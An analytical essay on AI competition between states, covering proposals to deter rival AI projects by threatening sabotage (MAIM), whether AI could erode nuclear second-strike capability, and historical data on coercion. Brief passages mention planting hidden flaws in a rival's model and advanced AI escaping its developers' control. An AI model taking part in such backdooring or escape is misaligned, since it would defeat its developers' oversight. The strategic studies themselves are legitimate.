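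Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a rival's project. Developers watch their training runs closely, so they would probably notice tampering and return to an earlier saved version. An attack on the hardware would have to reach different kinds of machines under different operators before anyone switched them off. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither ever halted the other's.

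Physical attacks would do more damage, but there may be too many targets. Mazarr, summarising a critique he wrote with two RAND colleagues, says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

A fast-growing industry would also replace its losses quickly. Suppose that a country has 100 units of AI computing power and plans to add 100 next year, 200 the year after and 400 in the third year, so that its total doubles annually. An attack now destroys 90 units, but construction continues as planned:

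| Time since the attack | Total without the attack | Total after the attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | about 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | about 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | about 2 months |

The delay is how much earlier the country would have reached its current total computing power without the attack. Destroying nine-tenths of its computing power sets it back less than a year, and most of that delay soon disappears. A government could reduce the loss further by giving its leading project the surviving chips that other companies had been using. To do lasting harm, the attacker would have to cut off the supply of new chips or keep attacking data centres as they opened, which would be hard to pass off as a limited strike.

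A short delay might still be enough. Delaney counts Chinese sabotage as effective if it sets American AI back by at least six months, which is nearly as long as the average American lead since 2023. Sabotage could also damage trust in the models that survived it. If China planted hidden flaws in an American model, or claimed to have, the United States might hesitate to use it in its armed forces.

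The prospect of delay may not deter a rival. Strategists distinguish *deterrence by denial*, which threatens to make an action fail, from *deterrence by punishment*, which threatens harm in response even if the action succeeds. Threatening to sabotage an AI project is deterrence by denial. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

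This objection depends on what a state gets for holding back. Let V be the value of winning the race, K the cost of trying, s the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, and W the value of holding back. Racing pays if

(1 − s)V − K > W.

Suppose trying to build the lead costs a state 5% of what winning is worth. If holding back is worth nothing, the threat of sabotage will deter it only if sabotage is more than 95% likely to work. If a sabotaged state would also suffer punishment as large as the prize, a chance of about 48% would be enough. But if holding back were worth half as much as winning, perhaps because the two countries had agreed to share the benefits of AI, a 45% chance would be enough without any punishment.

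With these invented numbers, a good settlement discourages racing as much as a severe punishment does. It would also avoid a danger that concerns Abecassis. He expects governments with weak means of sabotage to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make escalation much more likely. But he thinks cautious leaders might hold back even when the odds favoured racing, because they would not want to lose a huge investment or start a war.

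Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to divert resources from research to protection, and if it ignored repeated warnings, others would learn how dangerous its intentions were. Rivals could also reserve their most serious threats for a recursion, which would make safer methods of development more attractive. They doubt that any state would keep racing under these conditions, but slowing a determined state is easier than deterring it.

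### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The leader can deter sabotage with threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. They think China's leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

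The threat is also weaker because governments treat training an AI model as ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before anyone built a strategy around them. There might be no such clear evidence of AI's power before a rival has to act.

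Rehman and colleagues fear that the threat of sabotage would be profoundly destabilising if governments did take it seriously. Rivals would study each other's research with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr quotes from their critique. Rehman and colleagues also call the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals would be defending themselves. But both governments could believe they were acting in self-defence, so this argument would not make a crisis between them any safer.

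Delaney thinks a gradual series of attacks could make the threat more believable. The United States might dismiss a warning from Beijing, which has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, but it would find repeated sabotage harder to ignore. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise describe early attacks as a way to show that a rival has crossed a line.

They also claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. This is true of denial, because a wrecked data centre is useless whoever wrecked it. But sabotage cannot serve as a warning unless the rival learns who did it and why, and an attacker that makes this clear exposes itself to retaliation.

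Delaney estimates a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI effectively if it expected to lose nearly all its power, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Combined with his 70% for China's fears, this gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

These are one researcher's judgements, and the last two affect each other, since China would be more willing to attack if it expected the United States to give way. Delaney thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, though hawks could present any concession as weakness. He also thinks Washington would find it easier to back down if China slowed its own AI development in return. Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China because it has little hope of competing in AI, but this also means it has less AI development that it could offer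 to slow in exchange.

Whether MAIM would be desirable is a separate dispute. Delaney thinks the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and whether a future shared with China would be better than one dominated by the United States.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The resemblance between the two names hides large differences in how the threats work:

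| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | Threat of sabotage (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Destruction of the attacker's country | Loss of the AI project, with wider attacks if that fails |
| Timing | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival completes its project |
| Trigger | Missile launches, which satellites and radar can detect | Progress in research, which is gradual and partly hidden |
| Certainty | Very high, because enough weapons would survive a first strike | Unknown, because nobody has tried it on this scale |
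| Effect of carrying out the threat | Catastrophe for both countries | The danger recedes until the rival rebuilds |

Timing is probably the most important difference. A country with a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, has time to check whether an alarm is false. Under MAIM, a country that waits may lose its chance to act. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block its rival's sabotage. In his view, MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

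Wildeford and Delaney add that nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, whereas advanced AI might escape its developers' control. Both superpowers also came to understand what a nuclear war would mean, but no such shared understanding exists for attacks on AI projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics judge their proposal by the wrong standard. They say MAIM does not depend on retaliation and only has to prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. Some of the criticism is misplaced. Wildeford and Delaney warn that governments might be unable to trace attacks carried out by AI, but MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, and a missile strike would be easy to trace. However, the people who proposed MAIM contributed to the confusion. In a March 2025 op-ed for TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that the United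 States must make clear that destabilising projects would "provoke retaliation".

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They made this comparison in September 2025, before the second war with Iran, and the precedent looks less encouraging now. Unlike the United States and China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Governments could also use threats to protect AI projects. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Baum and colleagues' suggestion that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each could credibly threaten to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This is closer to nuclear deterrence, because the punishment would follow an attack. But it would do nothing to stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

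### What distributed computing, hardened sites and faster progress would change

If developers learned to train frontier models across many smaller sites instead of in a few huge data centres, a saboteur would need to hit more targets and would have fewer clues about where to look. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI-assisted inspections to help when AI development becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that the necessary tools do not yet exist and might arrive too late.

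States might agree to keep their computing power in a few large, declared places. The supporter of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that one state could also try to impose this rule by threatening any large underground data centre that a rival began to build. Construction takes a long time and is easier to detect than a change in research methods. Abecassis would go further by aiming the threat at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power, long before anyone could automate AI research. He admits that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

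Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative to racing. But they warn that if AI projects could withstand cyberattacks, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone and become unstable. Rivals could no longer test each other's resolve with milder, less risky attacks.

The leader's AI might itself protect against sabotage, since a system that is good at breaking into computer networks can also help its owner find and fix weaknesses. Sabotage might then be hardest just as the lead was becoming decisive. A rival that foresaw this would want to act earlier, when it had less evidence of danger and an attack would be harder to justify.

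Faster progress would leave rivals less time to notice a recursion, but it would also make each month of delay more valuable to them. If the leader were advancing at ten times today's pace, sabotage that stopped it for three months would prevent as much progress as now takes 30 months. However, a rival might get only one chance to attempt sabotage.

### Where the idea stood in 2026

No government has publicly adopted MAIM as its policy, but analysts continue to discuss attacks on AI projects. The CNAS report that proposed an exercise on stopping Chinese AGI, by the former national security official Jacob Stokes, also advised the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China got it first. It considered both cyberattacks and bombing. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented this as a call for air strikes, but the passages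 it quotes describe bombing as the most dangerous option and suggest that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The report also acknowledged that AGI's arrival might be neither a distinct nor an observable event, in which case Washington would not know when to use either option.

Two of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM in 2025 have since proposed roughly the opposite policy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop defences against new military uses of AI.

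The two approaches conflict over whether data centres should remain vulnerable. MAIM would leave them exposed so that each state can sabotage the other's AI projects, while the RAND proposals would protect them so that neither state is tempted to attack. Protection is safer if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, without giving one country a sudden advantage over another. If he is wrong, the stronger side's lead would grow rapidly, and protected data centres would leave the weaker side with fewer ways to interrupt it.

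Either approach would work better if governments could verify what their rivals were doing. In October 2026, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, predicted that a deadly AI accident would eventually push President Trump to negotiate a halt directly with Xi Jinping. But he told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that no technology yet existed to confirm with confidence that China had stopped. A state that threatened sabotage would have the same problem, because it could not credibly promise to leave a compliant rival alone if it could not tell whether that rival had complied.

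## Would nuclear weapons still protect the weaker side?

If sabotage fails and the lead matures, a nuclear-armed weaker side can still threaten the leader's cities. How well this protects it depends on its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a first strike. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to deprive a state of this ability if the state works to keep it (*One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues). Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could remove it by the mid-2030s. In a related essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he counts a state that could disarm all its rivals this way as having a decisive strategic advantage.

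### Why a few surviving warheads can be enough

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its few dozen warheads make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon points out that the thousands of extra warheads in the American arsenal do little to change this, provided that some North Korean warheads would survive an attack.

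Suppose the weaker side has N warheads and the attacker has a probability e of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average N(1 − e) warheads survive, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − eᴺ.

If the weaker side has 600 warheads and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, about 6 survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives is 99.8%. If the attack has a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead, the chance that at least one survives is still about 45%. To be 99% sure of destroying all 600, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 60,000.

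Missile defence lowers these figures. If it stops a share d of the surviving warheads, each of the original 600 has a chance of (1 − e)(1 − d) of getting through:

| Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 6 | 99.8% |
| 99% | 50% | 3 | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 99.9% | None | 0.6 | 45% |
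| 99.9% | 90% | 0.06 | 6% |

A defence that would be hopeless against 600 warheads might therefore be valuable against six.

In reality, the warheads' chances of survival are correlated. If all 600 were on six submarines, and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, six warheads would still survive on average, but the chance of any surviving would be only about 6%. A failure in the command system could be worse. If the attacker had a 50% chance of preventing the launch order from reaching anyone, the chance of retaliation would be at most 50%, however many warheads survived.

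A single failure that affects many strikes at once can also ruin the attack. If there is a 5% chance that decoys have fooled the attacker's entire tracking system, the attacker faces at least a 5% risk of retaliation from a largely intact arsenal, even if every missile hits what it was aimed at.

### How large the arsenals are

The United States deploys about 1,800 warheads and stores nearly 2,000 more, according to Acton and Panda's *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (2026). They think Russia's arsenal is probably a few hundred warheads larger. The Pentagon put China's arsenal in the low 600s as of 2024. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the other six nuclear-armed states each had fewer than 300 warheads in early 2025, and that North Korea had the fewest, at about 50. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired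 in February 2026.

China's 600 warheads may protect it less than one would expect from their number. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, used a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate that none of China's missiles in silos would survive an American first strike today, and no more than two or three would in 2035. China's submarines are noisy, and in a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States. Its truck-mounted missiles would be more likely to survive. If China had dispersed them on high alert, up to 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads might survive a strike in the 2030s.

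Thirty Chinese warheads could still devastate American cities. An American attack would also use up so many weapons that too few might remain to deter Russia. CSIS therefore considers it dangerous for Washington to try to exploit China's weakness. But the estimate doesn't assume any great advance in AI, so China would already be in a weak position if one came.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find because radar barely penetrates seawater and the ocean is vast and noisy. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensors. Pimpale imagines radar satellites that detect the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites that detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones that then follow them. He expects AI to make these systems affordable by doing most of the engineering.

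From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the Americans still never came close to being able to destroy every Soviet weapon at once.

An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Navies can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keep the real ones close to home. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the great powers could even put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

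### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which they hide under bridges or in tunnels and move between hiding places. Finding them means searching huge numbers of images and intercepted signals for a few known shapes and patterns of activity, and AI is already good at tasks like this.

The attacker has to destroy a launcher before it moves too far. If the launcher can drive at speed v and t is the time between the last sighting and the strike, it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

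π(vt)².

A mobile launcher travelling at 40 km/h could be anywhere within a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres half an hour after it was located. If AI and faster missiles cut the delay between locating the launcher and striking it to ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 140 square kilometres, a much easier target for nuclear weapons. If the launcher then doubles its speed, the circle grows to about 560 square kilometres. Launchers mostly follow roads, so the real search area would be smaller.

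The weaker side can respond without advanced AI. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) suggests covering roads with nets, building decoys, sending fewer radio signals and feeding false information to the enemy's analysts. In a crisis the weaker side could also attack the satellites that watch its launchers.

Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 is a recent test. After years of preparation, which included smuggling drones into Iran, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, about a third of Iran's force. This sharply reduced the number of missiles Iran fired at once. But even by Israel's count, most of the launchers survived, and that would be a disaster for an attacker if the surviving launchers carried nuclear weapons.

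### Disrupting command and control

A state could keep its warheads and still fail to retaliate if it could not detect the attack or send the order to launch. AI-assisted hackers might blind its warning systems or block its messages. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this risk could grow as governments replace analogue equipment with digital systems. Pimpale thinks that hackers are unlikely to take over a warning system, but that they could confuse or delay it long enough for missiles to land.

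Governments protect these networks more carefully than almost any others. Fearon recommends isolating them completely from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes, which no computer can guess. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. An attacker would have to stay inside the enemy's network undetected, and testing malware there would risk a response because it might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

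Retaliation may not need an order. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. A successful cyberattack might therefore give the attacker only a few hours to hunt for weapons.

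### Intercepting missiles

The United States might be able to shoot down one long-range missile today, but it could not stop a large attack. Interceptors have to hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, among decoys that look the same, within half an hour of launch. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American plans for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

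Missile defence has also cost more than the missiles it is meant to stop. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to counter them. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this. If the leader's interceptors cost $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, the leader could fill low orbit with interceptors. American planners proposed orbiting interceptors in the 1980s and are considering them again for President Trump's Golden Dome.

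Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth, but his evidence supports a smaller reduction. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their budgets on research and development and 21% to 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, 31% to 51% of their costs would remain. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to cut the cost of components and manufacturing by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks components could become much cheaper because much of their price pays for engineering and testing. Even so, his example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold fall in cost.

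The weaker side would also have years to respond, because nobody can launch thousands of interceptors in secret. It could add decoys or build missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also deliver nuclear weapons in ways that missile defences can't stop. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's cities.

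### Whether a leader would dare to strike

The fear that technology will defeat nuclear deterrence is older than modern AI. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that mutual assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning seventeen years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. In 2017 they argued that missiles had become far more accurate than during the Cold War. Pimpale infers that a leader could use much smaller warheads, kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and so feel less horror at striking first. But small warheads work only if the attacker knows exactly where each target is, so they would be of little use against a launcher somewhere in 140 square kilometres of countryside.

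Fearon argues mainly that even an attacker with a superintelligent system could not reliably calculate the odds of success in advance. Thousands of steps would have to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse them against the real targets, so the system would lack the data it needed. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that combining so much uncertain sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that he also expects AI to improve deception, which would make AI a "fog of war machine".

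If the leader would lose ten times as much from retaliation as it hoped to gain by attacking, it should attack only if the chance of retaliation was below 10%. If the weaker side had 600 warheads, each with an independent chance of surviving, and the leader had no missile defence, the strike would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each warhead. The leader would also have to trust its estimate of that chance.

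Some strategists think a leader might accept a strike that leaves the weaker side with a few warheads. American war plans include strikes on enemy nuclear forces to limit the damage from a war that seems unavoidable, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Critics reply that even a few surviving warheads would do unacceptable harm. Acton and Panda note that there is no evidence to settle this dispute, since no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. A few surviving warheads protect the weaker side only if the leader is unwilling to lose a few cities.

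The weaker side's safety also depends on whether it can adapt as fast as the leader's AI improves. It would notice new satellites and interceptors long before they were ready. But if the leader suddenly became much better at analysing data it already collected, the weaker side might not notice. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this one of the most plausible ways for a dangerous gap to open. But they think armed forces would need time to test and trust the new system, even if the breakthrough happened overnight.

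### How a frightened state might respond

A government that doubts its deterrent will try to restore it, and most of its options make accidental war more likely.

The weaker state could build more warheads. Against an attack that is 99.9% effective, doubling an arsenal from 600 to 1,200 raises the chance that at least one warhead survives from 45% to 70%. For six to survive on average, the state would need 6,000. That many would be expensive, harder to guard and alarming to the leader, which might suspect preparations for a first strike. American planners generally assign two warheads to each enemy silo, so building a new silo may only lead the United States to add two warheads.

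A faster and cheaper option is *launch on warning*, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. This lets silos that could not survive a strike still deter one, but it makes false alarms far more dangerous. Suppose a warning system detects every attack and gives a convincing false alarm once a decade, while the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. Only about 1% of its alarms will be real. Even if a severe crisis raises the yearly chance of attack to one in ten, half the alarms will be false, and launching in response to any of those would start a nuclear war by mistake.

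Delegating launch authority to the crews of missile trucks protects against an attack on the country's leaders or communications, because the enemy gains little by cutting the crews off from the capital. But each crew could then launch by mistake or without authorisation. If each of 100 crews had a one-in-10,000 chance of launching wrongly in a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 1% a year, or 18% over twenty years. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about countries with less money and less experience managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

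Automation would remove the delay altogether. In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI because new weapons leave so little time to react. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes their case and the Soviet experience that counts against it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike also contributed to a nuclear scare that November, when Moscow raised its forces' readiness during a NATO exercise.

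Keeping a person in charge may not be enough. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that nuclear and AI experts at a February 2026 meeting valued slow decisions because they leave time for diplomacy. The federation recommends that no AI system have authority to launch nuclear weapons. A state that expects to lose its weapons within minutes would find this advice hard to follow.

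Fearon considers a planned surprise attack unlikely even if AI improves its odds of success. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A weaker side that had put its missiles on a hair trigger would be harder to disarm, but it could also be provoked more easily into launching them during such a crisis.

### What a nuclear threat cannot prevent

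Nuclear weapons are much better at preventing conquest than at preventing smaller losses. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome often wins.

Suppose a government counts nuclear war as a loss of 100 and conquest as a loss of 90. It would accept up to a 90% risk of nuclear war to avoid conquest, but at most a 5% risk to keep a remote island worth 5. The side with the AI lead could exploit this by taking one small thing after another. Ten losses of 5 add up to 50, but none of them justifies more than a 5% risk by itself. The weaker side has reason to take a larger risk only if it treats the first loss as the start of a series, and the leading side will have trouble telling whether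 it does.

Recent wars show that nuclear weapons give little protection against limited attacks. Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, recounts that Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers with drones anyway in June 2025, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Ukraine also seized some territory in Russia's Kursk region. But Acton and Panda think Russia's arsenal probably did make Washington more reluctant to let Ukraine join NATO.

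An AI leader might therefore try hacking, economic pressure, propaganda or the seizure of disputed territory, keeping each step too small to justify nuclear war. It could also harass the weaker side's nuclear forces, for example by following its submarines. The weaker side could still resist. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that sanctions and cyberattacks have a poor record of forcing nuclear-armed states to give up things they care about. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but have not persuaded it to disarm.

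### States without nuclear weapons

Most countries have no nuclear weapons and could not threaten an AI leader with comparable harm, but they could look for a nuclear-armed protector. The United States promises to defend more than thirty allies. However, a protector has less at stake than the country it protects, so it will accept less risk. In the auction example, an ally worth 20 to its protector justifies at most a 20% risk of nuclear war, even if the ally faces conquest. If the United States were itself the AI leader, its allies would depend on the state they might need protection from. Denmark has already had to consider this because President Trump has threatened its territory.

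A country could also try to build its own bomb, but this would take years and might provoke attacks like those Iran has suffered. AI may make chemical and biological weapons easier to obtain, though Fearon notes that a state would find it hard to use germs without infecting its own people.

Conventional defence offers more hope against invasion. Fearon suspects that better AI targeting would favour defenders once several countries had it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground. A state without nuclear weapons could then make itself hard to occupy. It would still have little protection if the leading state chose to bomb its cities or cripple its economy instead, because it could not threaten to do the same in return.

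## When do weaker states give in to a superior power?

Weaker states often refuse a stronger state's demands, even when refusal leads to a war they will probably lose. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union threatened four small neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed to host Soviet troops, and within a year the Soviet Union had annexed all three. Finland refused to hand over territory and fought. It lost the war and about a tenth of its land, but it kept its independence.

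### How often threats work

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied fully in 87 cases (41.4%). Two studies of threats to defend an ally found success rates of 59% and 50%. This fits the common view that it is harder to force a state to change course than to deter it from acting, although the situations may differ too much for a fair comparison.

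Powerful states did worse than weak ones:

| State making the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its armed forces than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

Only six threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones succeeded, and Sechser thinks nuclear weapons could plausibly have been involved in only one, a Soviet threat against France during the 1956 Suez crisis. Visible preparation mattered more than nuclear weapons. Threats succeeded half the time when the challenger mobilised troops or made some other show of force, and one time in eight when it didn't.

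The United States has a poor record at coercion too. Robert Art and Patrick Cronin studied 15 prominent American attempts and found that none fully succeeded, according to the political scientist Matthew Cebul.

### Why threats from strong states fail

One explanation for resistance is that a government expects more demands if it yields to the first. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* adds a possible second dispute to the bargaining model of war. Suppose the leading state has an even chance of winning a war and does not know how determined the other government is. War would do harm worth 0.2 of the stake to an irresolute government and 0.05 to a determined one. In a single dispute, the irresolute government would give up as much as 0.7 of the stake to avoid war, and the determined one 0.55.

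If the irresolute government hands over 0.7, the leader learns that it is irresolute and demands 0.7 again next time. If it fights, the leader takes it for a determined government and later demands only 0.55. Suppose the government gives the next dispute half the weight of this one, because that dispute may never happen. The 0.15 it would save later is then worth 0.075 now, so it refuses any demand above 0.625. If it weighs both disputes equally, it refuses any demand above 0.55, as a determined government would.

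A leader that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return. But Sechser argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate how much compensation the target needs. In 1939 Stalin's negotiators tried to find out how much Finland would concede by pointing at a map and asking about one island after another. The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Stalin expected an easy victory, so he barely reduced his demands, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

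Strong states also take more risks because they lose less in a war. Suppose the leader's own losses from war are 0.2 in the example above. By Sechser's formula, which treats every level of confidence about the opponent as equally likely, the chance that the leader's first demand leads to war is about 7%. If new weapons double the opponent's losses and cut the leader's to 0.05, the chance rises to about 22%, partly because a large concession now brings the leader more. Strength is still an advantage despite strong states' low success rate, because they gain more on average, partly by making demands that a weaker state would not dare to make.

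This pattern should disappear if the advantage is extreme, because even a determined opponent would then hand over everything, as in the earlier bargaining example. Few of the states in Sechser's data had such an advantage over an opponent whose limits they knew.

But some demands are too dangerous to accept, however poor the weaker state's chances in a war. Phil Haun, a political scientist and former US Air Force officer, argues in *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015) that weak states resist a great power when they have some means of doing so and its demands threaten the survival of the state or its regime. In 2003 President Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. Saddam had little reason to think he would be safe in exile, and he stayed. A ruler in his position might have given up weapons or territory, but he had nothing to gain from a settlement that removed him from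 power.

Demands to change another state's leadership appear in only 23 of the 210 cases, so they cannot account for most of the failures. Territorial demands are far more common, and some of these also threaten a state's survival, as the Finns believed of the demands they faced. Other threats fail because the stronger side wants them to. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum it expected Serbia to reject, because it wanted a justification for war.

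An AI leader that wanted submission would therefore do better to leave the other government in power and convince it that no further demands would follow. Convincing it is difficult for a very strong state. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes threats more believable but promises of restraint less so.

### What the record leaves out

These statistics leave out cases where a leading state gets its way without threatening anyone. Sechser included only explicit demands, so that he could be sure both sides understood them. He thinks leaving out implicit demands is a smaller problem for studying compellence than for studying deterrence, because it is hard to hint at a demand for something specific. But a government that can guess what a powerful neighbour wants may offer it before being asked.

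Some invented numbers show how far this could distort the results. A strong state and a weak one each have 100 disputes:

| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent gives way before any threat | 60 | 5 |
| State makes an explicit threat | 40 | 20 |
| Opponent complies with the threat | 14 | 12 |
| Recorded success rate | 35% | 60% |
| Share of all disputes won without war | 74% | 17% |

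The recorded rates are close to those in Sechser's data, although here the strong state gets its way more than four times as often. The opponents that fear it most have already given in, so it threatens only the stubborn ones. The weak state lets most disputes go and makes a threat only when it has a good chance of success. Nobody knows the true numbers, because historians cannot count all the concessions that governments made quietly.

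Sechser also left out cases in which a state took what it wanted and then dared the owner to take it back. A state with far better AI might do this often, for instance by entering a rival's computer networks instead of demanding access to them. The stronger side may still win after its threat fails. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies drove the Iraqi army out the following year.

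### Whether nuclear superiority helps

Nuclear superiority is the nearest historical parallel to a large technological lead, and researchers disagree about whether it has helped states get their way. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's book on nuclear coercion, analyses more than 200 explicit threats and finds that nuclear states succeed no more often than others, even when they have more nuclear weapons than their opponents. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats are not believable in these disputes, because the threatening state's survival is rarely at stake and using the weapons would do it more harm than good.

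In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) reaches the opposite conclusion. He studied 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win, he thinks because it could accept greater risks. His sample differs from Sechser and Fuhrmann's in that it covers crises between nuclear-armed states, which a state could win by defending what it already had.

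Kroenig's result may not be reliable. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result depended heavily on how he classified the cases and which statistical model he used. Their results pointed instead to the value of a secure second-strike capability. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that findings conflict because researchers study different crises, which vary in how they could turn into nuclear war and in what each side can learn about the other during them.

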